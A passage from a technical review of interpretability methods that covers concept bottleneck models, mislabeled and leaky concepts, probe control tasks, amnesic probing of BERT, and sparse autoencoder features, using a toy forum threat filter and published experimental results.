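This may make a correction more consistent, but the correction's effect no longer equals the concept's weight times the change in its score, so the explanation has to give the combined effect. The update also does little if the learned covariance is small, which Marcou and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

The previous section's test, which checks whether accuracy falls when the model receives true concept values, is coarser. A model trained with the intervention loss may pass it because that loss directly rewards good performance on it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also retrains models with the concept labels shuffled among the images, so any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the concepts' meanings. The label-free CBM leaked strongly in these experiments.

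Correcting concepts also can't repair a corrupted residual. When *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) mixed inputs with an equal amount of random noise, a model that lets unconstrained input information bypass the concepts made large errors, which were hard to reduce even when researchers corrected every concept.

### Useful corrections and faithful sums

Whether corrections help is a separate question from whether the sum is faithful. In the filter with the cancelling residual, the sum describes the last step of the decision exactly before and after the correction, but the correction still causes a mistake. Debot and Marra point out that a model can also respond well to corrections while its side channel carries much of the information behind its predictions.

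Espinosa Zarlenga focuses mainly on usefulness, and judges models by their accuracy, concept predictions and response to corrections. On these measures, the hybrid CBM is clearly better than the independent one. Debot and Marra ask whether a prediction depends only on information that people can interpret. A hybrid can do badly on that measure even if it responds well to corrections.

If a linear head receives only clean concept scores, the named contributions account for its entire output, including its mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, but this confuses the model's output with the correct label. When the model is wrong, the contributions explain its output but not why the correct answer is different. In a hybrid CBM, part of the reason for the output is in the unnamed term. An auditor who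 needs to know why the model made a particular diagnosis may therefore not want a hybrid, although a radiologist who wants to correct a finding and get a better diagnosis may reasonably prefer one.

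## Concepts that measure something other than their name

A radiologist who corrects a finding assumes that the score with that name measures the finding. A weighted sum is calculated the same way whether or not this is true. Suppose the forum filter's "threat" score is 1 for every message in capital letters and 0 for all others. With the constant of −2.0 and the weight of +4.0, the filter handles four messages without insults or quotations as follows.

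| Message | Real threat? | "Threat" score | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I WILL HURT YOU | Yes | 1 | +2.0 | Block |
| I will hurt you | Yes | 0 | −2.0 | Allow |
| HAPPY BIRTHDAY | No | 1 | +2.0 | Block |
| Happy birthday | No | 0 | −2.0 | Allow |

These are the totals that the filter computes, so the sum fits its output perfectly. The filter can also be accurate if most threats on the forum are in capitals. Suppose a test set has 100 threats, 96 of them in capitals, and 900 harmless messages, 18 of them in capitals. If the moderators want to block only threats, the filter decides 978 of the 1,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 97.8%. Renaming the score "capitals" would make the false explanation true without changing the totals, the fit or the accuracy.

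A mislabeled concept like this one can have several causes. The training labels may be wrong, or the direction may come from other data. The score may follow a cue that usually accompanies the concept, or someone may have picked the wrong name for a direction after training.

### Directions learned on other images

Few datasets have concept labels, so developers often train concept probes on a separate dataset and apply them to their task's images. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* examines the errors this introduces. It calls a set of concept directions faithful if their scores have the lowest possible expected error against the true concepts on the task's images. This definition leaves out the head, which could otherwise make up for bad directions.

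The paper limits the error with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

error on task images ≤ error on training images + d/2 + Ω + λ

The divergence d measures how much the two collections differ, and Ω allows for the limited number of images. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single probe could have on both collections. To estimate d, researchers train a linear classifier to tell from the activations which collection an image belongs to. If its error rate is ε, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). This estimate requires no concept labels for the task images.

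Suppose a probe is wrong on 2% of images like those it learned from. If the classifier that tells the two collections apart is wrong 45% of the time, d is 0.2, and the probe's error on the task is at most 12% plus the last two terms. If the classifier is wrong only 5% of the time, d is 1.8 and the limit rises to 92% plus those terms, which is too high to be informative. The divergence is therefore more useful for comparing collections than for predicting an error rate.

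The paper treats λ as negligible because it assumes that a concept such as "striped" means the same in both collections. Even if it does, λ may not be negligible, because the probe is linear and there may be no single direction that picks out stripes in both fabrics and birds.

For the artificial images from the section on linear concept layers, the paper compared probes trained on four kinds of concept examples. When the examples showed several objects that all shared the concept, the learned direction nearly matched the reference direction from the task's own images (cosine similarity 0.97). Only 70% of the concept predictions were correct, but the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes was still 99% accurate when applied to the probes' scores. The scores probably ranked the images well and only had the wrong cutoff. Training on abstract patterns gave higher concept accuracy, at 77%,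 but a worse direction, with a similarity of only 0.47, and the rule failed on most images.

The divergence correlated at more than 0.9 with the actual loss of accuracy between collections. In a second test, with bird photographs and Broden, a general collection of images with concept labels, the correlation was above 0.85. However, the design of the bird test partly guarantees this result. The positive examples of each concept came from one collection and the negative examples from the collection on which the probe would be used. When the collections differed, a probe could separate the examples by recognizing which collection each came from, which is also what the classifier used to compute d has to do.

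The paper uses this design because developers without labels for their own images often have to work this way. The design can also easily create the capitals problem. If the threat examples come from a gaming chat where everyone types in capitals, and the harmless examples come from the quiet forum, a "threat" probe can reach perfect training accuracy by detecting capitals.

### Labels from vision-language models

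Developers can avoid training the probe on a different collection of images from the task's by having a vision-language model, which relates images to text, label the task's images. The label-free CBM uses CLIP for this, and VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO. But the probe then learns the labeling model's mistakes.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* shows which mistakes matter for a linear probe trained with a standard loss. Take the weights that fit the machine-made labels best. At those weights, the slope of the loss on the true labels is proportional to

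average of (machine label − true label) × activation

If this average is zero for every activation, the weights also fit the true labels best. Suppose the labeling model marks harmless messages as threats whenever they are in capitals. Its errors then correlate with any activation that responds to capitals, so the average isn't zero and the fit gives those activations weight.

The paper describes random errors as harmless because they are unrelated to the activations. Random label flips don't strictly meet this condition, because a flip can only lower a true 1 or raise a true 0, so the error depends on the concept. But they do little harm on average. With a squared loss and a share γ of labels flipped, the best fit becomes γ + (1 − 2γ) times the original score. At γ = 0.25, scores of 0 and 1 become 0.25 and 0.75, so a cutoff of 0.5 still separates them.

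The table shows how often the trained probes agreed with their training labels and with the true concepts on the artificial images. The last column is the accuracy of the correct rule. The first three rows are label-free CBMs, and the fourth is a VLG-CBM. DINOv3 is another image model.

| Source of labels | Match with training labels | Match with true concepts | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped | 75% | 98% | 98% |
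| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 4% |

The probe trained on randomly flipped labels recovered the true concepts almost perfectly, but the probe trained on CLIP's labels reproduced CLIP's errors. Learned heads were again at least 99% accurate in all four cases.

In the last row, the concept scores are nearly useless even though concept accuracy is 85%. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, color and texture, there are at least ten concepts, and each image contains only three. Always answering "absent" would then be right at least 70% of the time. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, which the paper attributes to the gap between natural photographs and simple shapes on a white background.

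Two of the paper's measures, the average size of the label errors and the errors' correlation with the activations, assess labels directly, but neither is sufficient alone. Grounding DINO had a slightly lower average correlation (0.142) than CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), which makes it the paper's preferred labeler by this criterion. But its model did far worse than the other two with the correct rule. Both measures also require true labels for at least a sample of images.

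Comparing directions can also mislead. The probe trained on randomly flipped labels made nearly perfect predictions, but its cosine similarity with the reference directions was only 0.02, lower than CLIP's 0.05. If the activations fill only part of their space, very different directions can give the same scores.

### Expert labels and model labels compared

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared expert labels with labels from vision-language models on three image datasets. They gave every model the same list of expert-defined concepts, so differences in vocabulary couldn't affect the result.

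Label quality varied widely. On bird photographs, Grounding DINO had an average precision (the share of its positive labels that were correct) of 97% and a recall (the share of present concepts that it found) of 90%. On photographs of celebrities, the best labeler was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On artificial 3D shapes, the best was CLIP, with 32% precision and 30% recall. Because the shapes and colors were simple, Debole and colleagues suspect the images' artificial style caused the low scores.

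They then trained CBMs on these labels. The first number in each table cell is the final label's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the second measures concept quality. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Images | Expert labels | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
| Celebrities | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
| Birds | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

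The label-free CBM predicted labels about as well as the expert-trained model on all three datasets, but its concepts were much worse. On the celebrity dataset, where the task was to predict gender, both models with machine-made labels beat the expert-trained one. VLG-CBM had fairly good concepts on the bird dataset, the only one where Grounding DINO's labels were good.

The exact concept figures are doubtful. Debole and colleagues describe the measure as an average AUC, but an AUC of 0.25 would mean that images without a concept usually score higher than images with it. They seem more likely to have calculated a different quantity. The comparison between models is still informative because they measured every model the same way.

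### When random errors do not average out

Human labeling mistakes can also do great damage, even when they are random. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label with a fixed probability before training, and in some runs changed class labels at the same rate. Changing the concept labels alone did almost as much harm as changing both.

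| Labels flipped | Bird concepts | Bird species | Animal species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 41.9% |

This seems to contradict the probe's recovery from 25% random label flips, but the difference probably comes from the model and the data. The probe was a linear layer on fixed activations, while Park and colleagues trained a deep network on only a few thousand bird photographs, and a deep network can memorize individual wrong labels. Many bird attributes are also rare. If 10% of birds have an attribute and 40% of labels are flipped, 42% of the images are labeled as having it, but only one in seven of those does.

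The losses were concentrated in a small group of concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average across all 112, and about 23% of the concepts qualified. Any uneven loss would produce some such group, but the gap here was very large, with accuracy at 40% noise of 39.6% for susceptible concepts and 98.6% for the others. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were susceptible, which explains how a modest fall in average concept accuracy could ruin the species predictions.

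Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but there may be a simpler explanation. The 112 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as wing color, so a species with one attribute from each group would have 25% of them. A network that learns little from noisy labels will tend to predict "absent". This is correct for most attributes, but it misses the ones the bird has, which are also the ones that identify the species.

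Noise also changed the head's weights. For Le Conte's sparrow, the largest weights changed little at 20% noise, but at 40%, "grey back" lost most of its weight and irrelevant attributes gained influence. Correcting every concept score therefore couldn't repair the model. It raised species accuracy to 99.8% when the training labels were clean, but only to 53.1% when they had 40% noise.

With 20% of labels flipped, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five random ones raised it to 56.2%. Accuracy reached 75.2% when the uncertain concepts were corrected and the training method also favored weights whose loss stays low under small changes. With 40% of labels flipped, the same combination reached only 8.0%.

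### Scores that depend on the rest of the picture

Even with correct labels, a score can follow a cue outside its concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tests for this by defining a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it, such as the pixels of a bird's tail for "tail color". A score that measures its concept shouldn't change when only the rest of the image does. The paper uses three tests:

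- An adversarial test searches for the change outside the region that alters the score most.
- An in-distribution test takes real images with the same true concept value and finds the largest difference between their scores.
- A masking test covers either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept, and compares the effects on the score.

In the simplest experiment, each image contained shapes at fixed positions, and each shape was independently a triangle or a square. Every concept predictor was perfectly accurate, but the adversarial test could still change a concept's score, which ranged from 0 to 1, by at least 0.4 on average without altering the shape that the concept described. For the deepest networks, which had seven layers, the change exceeded 0.9. Stronger regularization and training on adversarial examples didn't bring the change below 0.6 without a loss of accuracy.

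The adversarial test finds the worst possible change, which may never occur in practice. The masking results are closer to ordinary use. The table shows the average change in concept scores. "Scenes" are photographs of everyday objects, and ProbCBM is a CBM that represents each concept as a probability distribution.

| Images | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
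| Two shapes | Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Two shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Two shapes | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Scenes | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Scenes | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In the bird photographs, covering the relevant part had hardly more effect than covering an unrelated one. In one photograph with the tail masked, the model still predicted the tail's color, presumably from the colors of the head and body. The training data may encourage this. Some photographs hide the tail but still have a label for its color, so the network can only learn to guess the color from other parts.

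The paper recommends concept embedding models and ProbCBMs partly because they did better in the adversarial test. The two-shape rows don't support that advice. The standard CBM was the most vulnerable to adversarial changes, at 1.000, but under masking it responded almost only to the right shape, while the recommended models responded nearly as much to the wrong shape as to the right one.

Scores for images with the same true value also became more consistent as the training set included more concept combinations. But training sets with fewer combinations also had fewer images, so part of the improvement may come from having more data. The in-distribution test doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant regions either, because two images of a red wing can differ in the wing as well as in the background.

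### Names chosen after training

When an SAE or another method finds a direction without labels, people usually name it after the inputs that score highest on it. In the forum's test set, 114 messages are in capitals and 96 of those are threats. If the direction measures capitals, a random sample of 20 high-scoring messages would contain about 17 threats, and someone who saw that sample could reasonably name the direction "threat". A sample of low-scoring messages would rarely reveal the mistake, because only 4 of the 886 messages not in capitals are threats.

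Methods that name directions automatically by comparing them with words have the same problem. Debole and colleagues describe one that finds concepts with an SAE and names them with CLIP. They left it out of their comparison because researchers can't fix its list of concepts in advance, which makes its scores harder to compare with expert labels.

### Checking a name

The simplest check is concept accuracy, which compares scores with true labels on ordinary data. It can catch scores that have little to do with their names, as many do in the study by Debole and colleagues. The check is weak when the concept and the real cue usually occur together. In the forum's test set, the "threat" score has a concept accuracy of 97.8%, but 16% of the messages it marks as threats are harmless, so precision is more informative. For rare concepts, recall can reveal a score that almost always marks the concept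 absent.

Researchers can separate a concept from the cues that usually accompany it by testing the score on new combinations. If they collect 25 messages of each of the four kinds in the first table, the accuracy of the "threat" score drops to 50%, no better than chance. Heidemann and colleagues used the same approach when they tested concept predictors on uncorrelated shapes. But the test can't distinguish between cues that still occur together. If every new message in capitals also ends in an exclamation mark, and no other message does, researchers can't tell which of the two the score depends on.

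Editing an input can show directly which cue a concept's score responds to. Suppose "I WILL HURT YOU" scores 1. Changing it to lower case lowers the score to 0, although the threat remains. If the words are changed to "HAPPY BIRTHDAY" instead, the score stays at 1, although the threat is gone. These edits show that the score responds to capitals and not to the threat. This method works even if capitals and threats always occur together in the available data.

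Clean edits are harder to make in images. A black patch over a tail removes its color but also adds a black shape, so the patch itself may cause the change in score. This is less likely in the bird experiments, where filling the patch with average pixel values gave similar results. A score that passes an edit test may still depend on a cue that the edits didn't change.

### Mislabeled and leaky concepts

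A mislabeled score tracks something other than the concept it is named for. A score can also leak, meaning that it carries extra information, even when it tracks the right concept. The scores in the XOR example were leaky but not mislabeled, because each one correctly showed whether its concept was present. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar result for probes trained on the task's own images. The probes made no concept errors, but a leakage measure showed that the head was using extra information from their scores.

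The capitals score has the opposite problem. If the moderators want to block only threats, the true threat value already determines the correct decision, so the score adds no information about it and has zero leakage. The label-free CBM that Debole and colleagues trained on birds may be a real case. Its concepts were poor, but its measured leakage was only 0.01, because the true attributes predict the species at least as well as the model's concept scores do.

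Remedies for leakage don't fix such a score. Rounding has no effect because the score is already 0 or 1. Correcting the score to the true threat value raises the filter's accuracy from 97.8% to 100%, so a test that checks for a loss of accuracy after correction would miss the problem.

Both faults occur together if the forum also bans messages in capitals. The "threat" score then predicts the right decision for 996 of the 1,000 messages, and replacing it with the true threat value lowers that to 982. The score is still mislabeled, but it also carries information about the ban on capitals that no real threat score would have.

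## Probes on language models: what is encoded and what is used

A score can accurately measure the concept it is named after even if that concept doesn't affect the model's decision. Suppose the forum's filter is a large language model, and a probe on its activations detects with 99% accuracy whether a message is in French. The model needs this information to understand the message. But if it blocks the same insults in French as in English, its decisions don't depend on the language. A model encodes a concept if a probe can detect it in the model's activations, and uses the concept for a decision if the decision would change without that concept.

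What a probe shows also depends on the labels it is trained on. A probe trained on human labels for "insult" can show that the activations encode what people call an insult, but it isn't meant to explain the model's decisions and may be right about messages that the model gets wrong. To explain those decisions, researchers can train a probe on them instead and compare its weighted sum with the model's output. Even so, the fit depends on which activations accompany a decision, and these may not cause it.

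### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy may come from the probe rather than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

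| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech, but it can memorize almost any assignment of tags, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network of this size scored higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

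Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help the probe with both the linguistic task and the control task.

That explanation also reveals a weakness of the method, since success on random tags depends partly on how clearly the activations identify each word, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results.

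Researchers can also design controls for other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position, so that only position still helps predict the label. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

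A good control rules out memorization or a particular shortcut, but it can't show that the model uses the concept. A highly selective probe for French would still detect something that has no effect on the filter's decisions.

### Removing a concept from BERT

To test use, researchers can remove a concept from the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property and removed the direction w that it relied on:

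h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

The new activation h′ has no component along w, so that classifier no longer works. They then trained another classifier on the altered activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common value.

Any large change to the activations may damage the model, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time.

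| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT without property | BERT without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

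Probes identified the start and end of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt performance much more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information.

Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but their evidence for this is weaker. They removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was almost as harmful. They also gave the model the true value of the missing property and retrained its last step. This restored most or all of the accuracy for parts of speech, but for grammatical relations accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the removal must have destroyed other information too.

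The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing a property was close to zero. With only six properties, a correlation would have to be about 0.9 to be statistically significant, so the experiment can't show that the two are unrelated. It does show that high probe accuracy for a property doesn't guarantee that the model uses it.

The result for phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in the table. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. BERT therefore seems to make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess the word. Even if removing information at one layer has no effect,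 an earlier layer may have used it. The method also removes only information that a linear classifier can detect.

### Sparse probes and single neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for small sets of neurons that were enough to detect a concept. Each probe could use at most k neurons. With k = 1, a probe has only one weight and a constant, so it can memorize almost nothing. They tested over 100 properties, such as a text's language or a person's occupation, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

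Some neurons were active almost only on French text. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the smallest model's prediction error on French by 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, removing a French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. That model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, and may have other ways to represent French. The probe finds French neurons in both models, but only removing a neuron shows how much the model's predictions depend on it.

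Even a very accurate one-neuron probe can be mislabeled. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the random negative examples to affect the score. Neurons that appeared to detect athletes in particular sports mostly responded to anything about the sport, and the "hockey" neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

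A sum can also detect a concept that none of its terms represents. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that responded to "social security", but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested, but it would be wrong to label each neuron "social security". Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons if others carry the same information.

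### Writing an output as a sum of SAE features

An SAE turns an activation h into a sum of features, each with a strength zⱼ and a direction dⱼ, plus a remainder. To connect these features to a decision, let F(h) be an output such as the logit for blocking a message. Removing feature j changes the activation by −zⱼdⱼ. For a small change, the effect on the output is approximately

F(h without feature j) − F(h) ≈ −zⱼ (dⱼ·g)

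where g is the gradient, which shows how fast the output changes as each activation changes. The feature's contribution is therefore its score zⱼ times a weight dⱼ·g. If the score is 2 and the weight is 0.3, the contribution is +0.6, and removing the feature should lower the output by about 0.6. Because the layers after h are nonlinear, the weight can be different for every prompt, and the contributions may not add up to the whole output.

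Before interpreting the terms, researchers can check whether the SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's behavior. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the remaining layers. They then bound the original model's expected loss R(M):

R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

The proxy is the model with the reconstruction in place, limited to features that were active on a calibration dataset. ε is the average change in loss due to reconstruction, and η is the probability that a new text requires a feature the proxy excludes. Each such failure can add at most Δ, the width of the loss's range, to the loss. The full certificate also allows for sampling error. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, whose loss without the reconstruction was 5.3 bits.

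| Layer | Same top token as the model | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7 bits |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.1 bits |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.7 bits |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.2 bits |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if its bound is below 17.0 bits, the loss from giving every token the same probability. This standard is low, since layer 20 passes with enough data even though its reconstruction changes the model's top token almost two thirds of the time. The poor results for early layers may be partly due to the test, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features even if the SAE normally selects features another way. The certificate applies to the reconstruction as a whole, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that it does not cover the meaning or causal role of individual features.

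Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, tested both the reconstruction and the individual concepts. They adapted seven language models to classify news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. Their method, ClassifSAE, tries to explain the language model's decisions, including its mistakes. It trains an SAE together with a small classifier that has to reproduce those decisions from a subset of the features.

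Each method in the comparison produced 20 concepts. The researchers measured how often the model's decision stayed the same when they replaced its activation with the reconstruction. They also measured how often removing one concept from the reconstruction flipped the decision, counting only texts in which that concept was active. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Method | Decisions preserved | Decisions flipped |
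|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 88.9–98.5% | 2.0–16.0% |
| ConceptSHAP | 89.2–98.0% | 0.5–6.6% |
| HI-Concept | 98.3–99.7% | 7.3–33.8% |
| ClassifSAE | 95.9–98.4% | 9.9–17.6% |

Twenty concepts preserved nearly all the decisions, but preserving decisions is easier for tasks with few classes than for predicting the next word. A ClassifSAE concept flipped at most 18% of decisions on average, perhaps because other concepts overlapped with it or because the decisions were far from the decision boundary.

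HI-Concept had the largest effects on most models because its training directly rewards large effects, but its concepts were active on 39–62% of texts, compared with 8–10% for ClassifSAE. The texts that activated a ClassifSAE concept were also more similar in meaning. Concepts with the largest effects were therefore often harder to describe, and Le Bail and colleagues acknowledge that current methods don't fully reconcile large effects with concepts that are easy to describe.

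### Feature scores and the effects of interventions

Researchers often pick the SAE features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behavior, then change them to control the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail even when a probe learns from the model's own output.

In the simplest example from Guo and colleagues, two activations x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and the model's output is x₂. A probe that reads x₁ predicts the output perfectly and gets a coefficient of 1. But if researchers raise x₁ by 1 and leave x₂ alone, the output doesn't change. More ordinary text can't reveal that the model ignores x₁, because x₁ and x₂ never differ in it. Guo and colleagues also prove a general version. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in ordinary data, that data can't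 determine even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about the model. The gradient supplies the missing information for small changes.

When the gradient is available, the probe's error splits exactly into three parts:

change predicted by probe − first-order effect = slope error + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The slope error arises when a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's average local response. The omitted-variable term covers activations that normally change with the feature but stay fixed during the intervention, like x₂ in the example. The covariance term matters when a feature tends to be strongest on prompts where the model is unusually sensitive or insensitive to it.

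Guo and colleagues tested four models on tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and continuing patterns. The output was the log-probability of the answer. The second column in the table shows the median size of a feature's first-order effect as a share of its probe coefficient. The last two columns show how often the gradient and the probe correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output.

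| Model | Effect / probe coefficient | Gradient right | Probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures are below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it missed many features that were active only on earlier ones. Averaging over tokens fixed most of this problem, but the probes still overstated the effects. The calculations also used groups of at most eleven similar prompts, although checks for sampling noise supported the same conclusion.

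The ranking methods also picked different features. In each of 28 combinations of model and task, researchers steered the model with each feature at its maximum normal strength to find the one with the largest effect. Ranking by the gradient put this feature first in 16 combinations, a statistical importance test in 3, and the probe coefficient in 1. At five times the maximum normal strength, the gradient approximation failed for most features, so large interventions still need a direct test.

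In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. Removing the feature that the importance test ranked first barely changed that probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best way to steer a model.

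### What a feature's name predicts

A language model usually names an SAE feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name describes what the feature responds to. The feature's effect on the output may be quite different, as Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in a study of 6,800 features in two Gemma-2 models (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*).

Each feature has a list of the 20 tokens that its direction would promote if it fed straight into the model's output. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear in this list. Its output score is based on how much the best-ranked token from the list gains when the feature is amplified after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, but few features had both.

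For example, a feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair.

Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. That figure compares their results with earlier published scores for SAEs. On the same benchmark, the gain over their own unfiltered features was smaller, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, so other differences in method must account for part of the reported improvement. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

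A feature's name can describe both the texts that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) combined descriptions based on each, and the combination did best at predicting both.

A feature's name can also misdescribe the inputs it responds to. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* examined the best single feature for each of 113 classification tasks, using dataset labels rather than the model's decisions. One feature distinguished Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another helped distinguish human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, although it mostly responded to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a period.

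The paper's main test compared probes on SAE features with probes on ordinary activations. The SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of the datasets. When they could use every token in a text, they did better 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine tokens effectively. SAE features therefore gave little advantage in reading human-labeled concepts. This result doesn't show whether SAE features explain the model's own decisions.

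A good name should also let a reader predict when a feature will be inactive. Many features are inactive even on shortened versions of the texts used to describe them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) kept only features that were active on at least 15 texts in a sample of two million tokens and stayed active on at least 90% of the shortened texts. These two requirements excluded 35% of features on average in one collection of smaller SAEs. In another collection, they excluded 51% in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in SAEs with a million.

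### SAEs with random parts

Similar controls to those for probes exist for SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One version kept the feature directions fixed, and another fixed the part that determines when each feature is active. A third let the directions change, but kept their cosine similarity with the starting values at 0.8 or higher.

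| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

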